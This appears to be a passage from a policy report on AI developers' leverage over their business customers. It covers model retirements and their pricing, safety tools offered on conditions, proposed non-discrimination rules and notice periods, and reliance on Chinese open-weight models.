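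Retiring a model can also raise what customers pay. GPT-5 mini shuts down on 11 December 2026, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra as the replacement. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists the prices. Suppose Tarnbrook summarises 100,000 notes a month, using 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens for each.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Tarnbrook's monthly bill |
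|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $65 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (recommended) | $1.00 / $5.00 | $200 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $20 |

Following the recommendation would triple Tarnbrook's bill, but OpenAI also sells a model, Luna, that would cut it by more than two-thirds. Tarnbrook would have to test whether Luna's summaries are good enough. If they are, the retirement gives OpenAI hardly any power over the price.

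### Safety tools and fixes

A developer bargains with a safety tool or a fix when it demands a concession in return. For example, OpenAI would be bargaining if it offered Tarnbrook a repair for a known jailbreak only if Tarnbrook agreed to drop its other suppliers. Keeping a tool private or ending support for it doesn't count.

Anthropic keeps its Constitutional Classifiers private and OpenAI does the same with its Safety Reasoner, but they may have reasons other than bargaining power. A filter built for one company's models may be of limited use elsewhere, and attackers could practise against a public copy. OpenAI also gave away an open-weight version of Safety Reasoner's approach, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted to charge for access.

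Developers also end support for safety tools, such as OpenAI's testing platform, Evals. Losing a testing tool may reduce safety somewhat. But TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists Evals among several features that OpenAI scheduled to close, and it is hard to see what OpenAI could have gained from its customers by closing it.

The public accounts of the disputes over Windsurf, Cursor and Fable 5 don't describe a developer demanding anything in return for a safety tool or fix. This is weak evidence that such demands don't happen, because supply contracts are usually confidential and a customer that paid for a fix would have no reason to announce that its product had been unsafe.

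A developer could most easily make such a demand under a private licence to run a closed model on the customer's own machines, because it knows the customer and delivers each update separately. Outsiders are also least likely to see this kind of arrangement.

Regulators can demand documents that outsiders never get. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an investigation in which the US Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce AI chips in order to serve its partner, a big AI developer. In a similar inquiry, regulators could ask developers for their update agreements and records of any fixes they delivered late.

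Mythos 5.2 comes closest to a safety tool with conditions attached, because software makers can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Mozilla says Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as the previous version on measures of flaw-finding in scans of Firefox. Software makers outside the cybersecurity programme can use the model by subscribing to Claude Enterprise, which is an ordinary sale of a security tool. Anthropic would be using the model as leverage if it also required something unrelated, such as a promise not to use OpenAI's models.

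### Should developers have to treat customers alike?

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law barring AI developers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. The law would also cover a developer's own products, so a developer that sold a hospital assistant couldn't give it faster service than it gave Tarnbrook's assistant without a good reason. Developers could still sell different levels of service at different prices. They could also refuse customers involved in unlawful activity, hostile countries' AI projects, or misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

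English courts imposed a similar duty on inns in the fourteenth century, and American lawmakers later applied it to railways and telephone networks. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) also propose forbidding developers from using their customers' data to build copycat products. Wheeler once headed the US Federal Communications Commission, which has made neutrality rules for internet providers.

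Existing law offers less protection. US antitrust law often allows even a monopolist to refuse to deal with a competitor, according to Brookings, which thinks Congress is unlikely to change this soon. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids large platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a new act of Congress, partly because lawsuits would have to address one developer at a time.

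Their case depends on there being few suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took almost 90% of business spending on models at the end of 2025, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Brookings cites. That share probably overstates how much companies depend on them, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may pay the model's developer nothing. But companies that do depend on the three have reason to invest less if they can lose access at a few days' notice.

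One reply is that a company should be free to choose its customers. Anthropic has reason not to help OpenAI train its next model, and few people would want a law that forced it to. The proposal may allow for this, since a frontier developer and a hospital start-up are not similar customers. Windsurf is a harder case because it wasn't a frontier developer but seemed about to be bought by one. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have protected it. The distinction between frontier developers and other customers is also becoming less clear, because Cursor built its own coding model and helped train SpaceX's Grok models.

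Safety screening raises another problem because it deliberately treats customers differently. The exception for security risks would probably cover Mythos. It is less clear that it would cover Fable's limits on frontier AI development, because a rival that trains a large model isn't committing fraud or attacking anyone. OpenAI based its objection to SpaceX on earlier breaches of contract, which sounds like a fair reason to refuse a customer but was also a convenient one to use against a competitor. A regulator might need months to decide such a case, while a developer that sees real danger has to act the same day.

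A minimum notice period would avoid some of these difficulties. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, and Anthropic gave Windsurf five. A rule requiring 60 or 90 days, with an exception for emergencies, would give a start-up time to test another model without making developers supply their rivals indefinitely. It wouldn't stop a developer from withholding its next model, and neither would a neutrality rule if the developer kept that model solely for internal research.

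Competition may also help deter developers from withholding models. Brookings accepts that a refusal to deal hurts only customers who have no alternative supplier, and that in March 2026 a coding company could choose among similarly capable models from the three leading developers. It could also use Chinese open-weight models, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Casado estimated an 80% chance that a start-up seeking money from his firm was using a Chinese open model.

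Companies may not be able to rely on that alternative. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor told two US House committees it would explore giving up Chinese models. The committees concluded that the US had no open model with the price and performance the market needs, and proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. Under such a ban, Tarnbrook couldn't sell an assistant built on Kimi to a federally run veterans' hospital in the US. Muse Spark Open is an American alternative, though Meta's revenue clause applies to larger companies that want to sell access to it.
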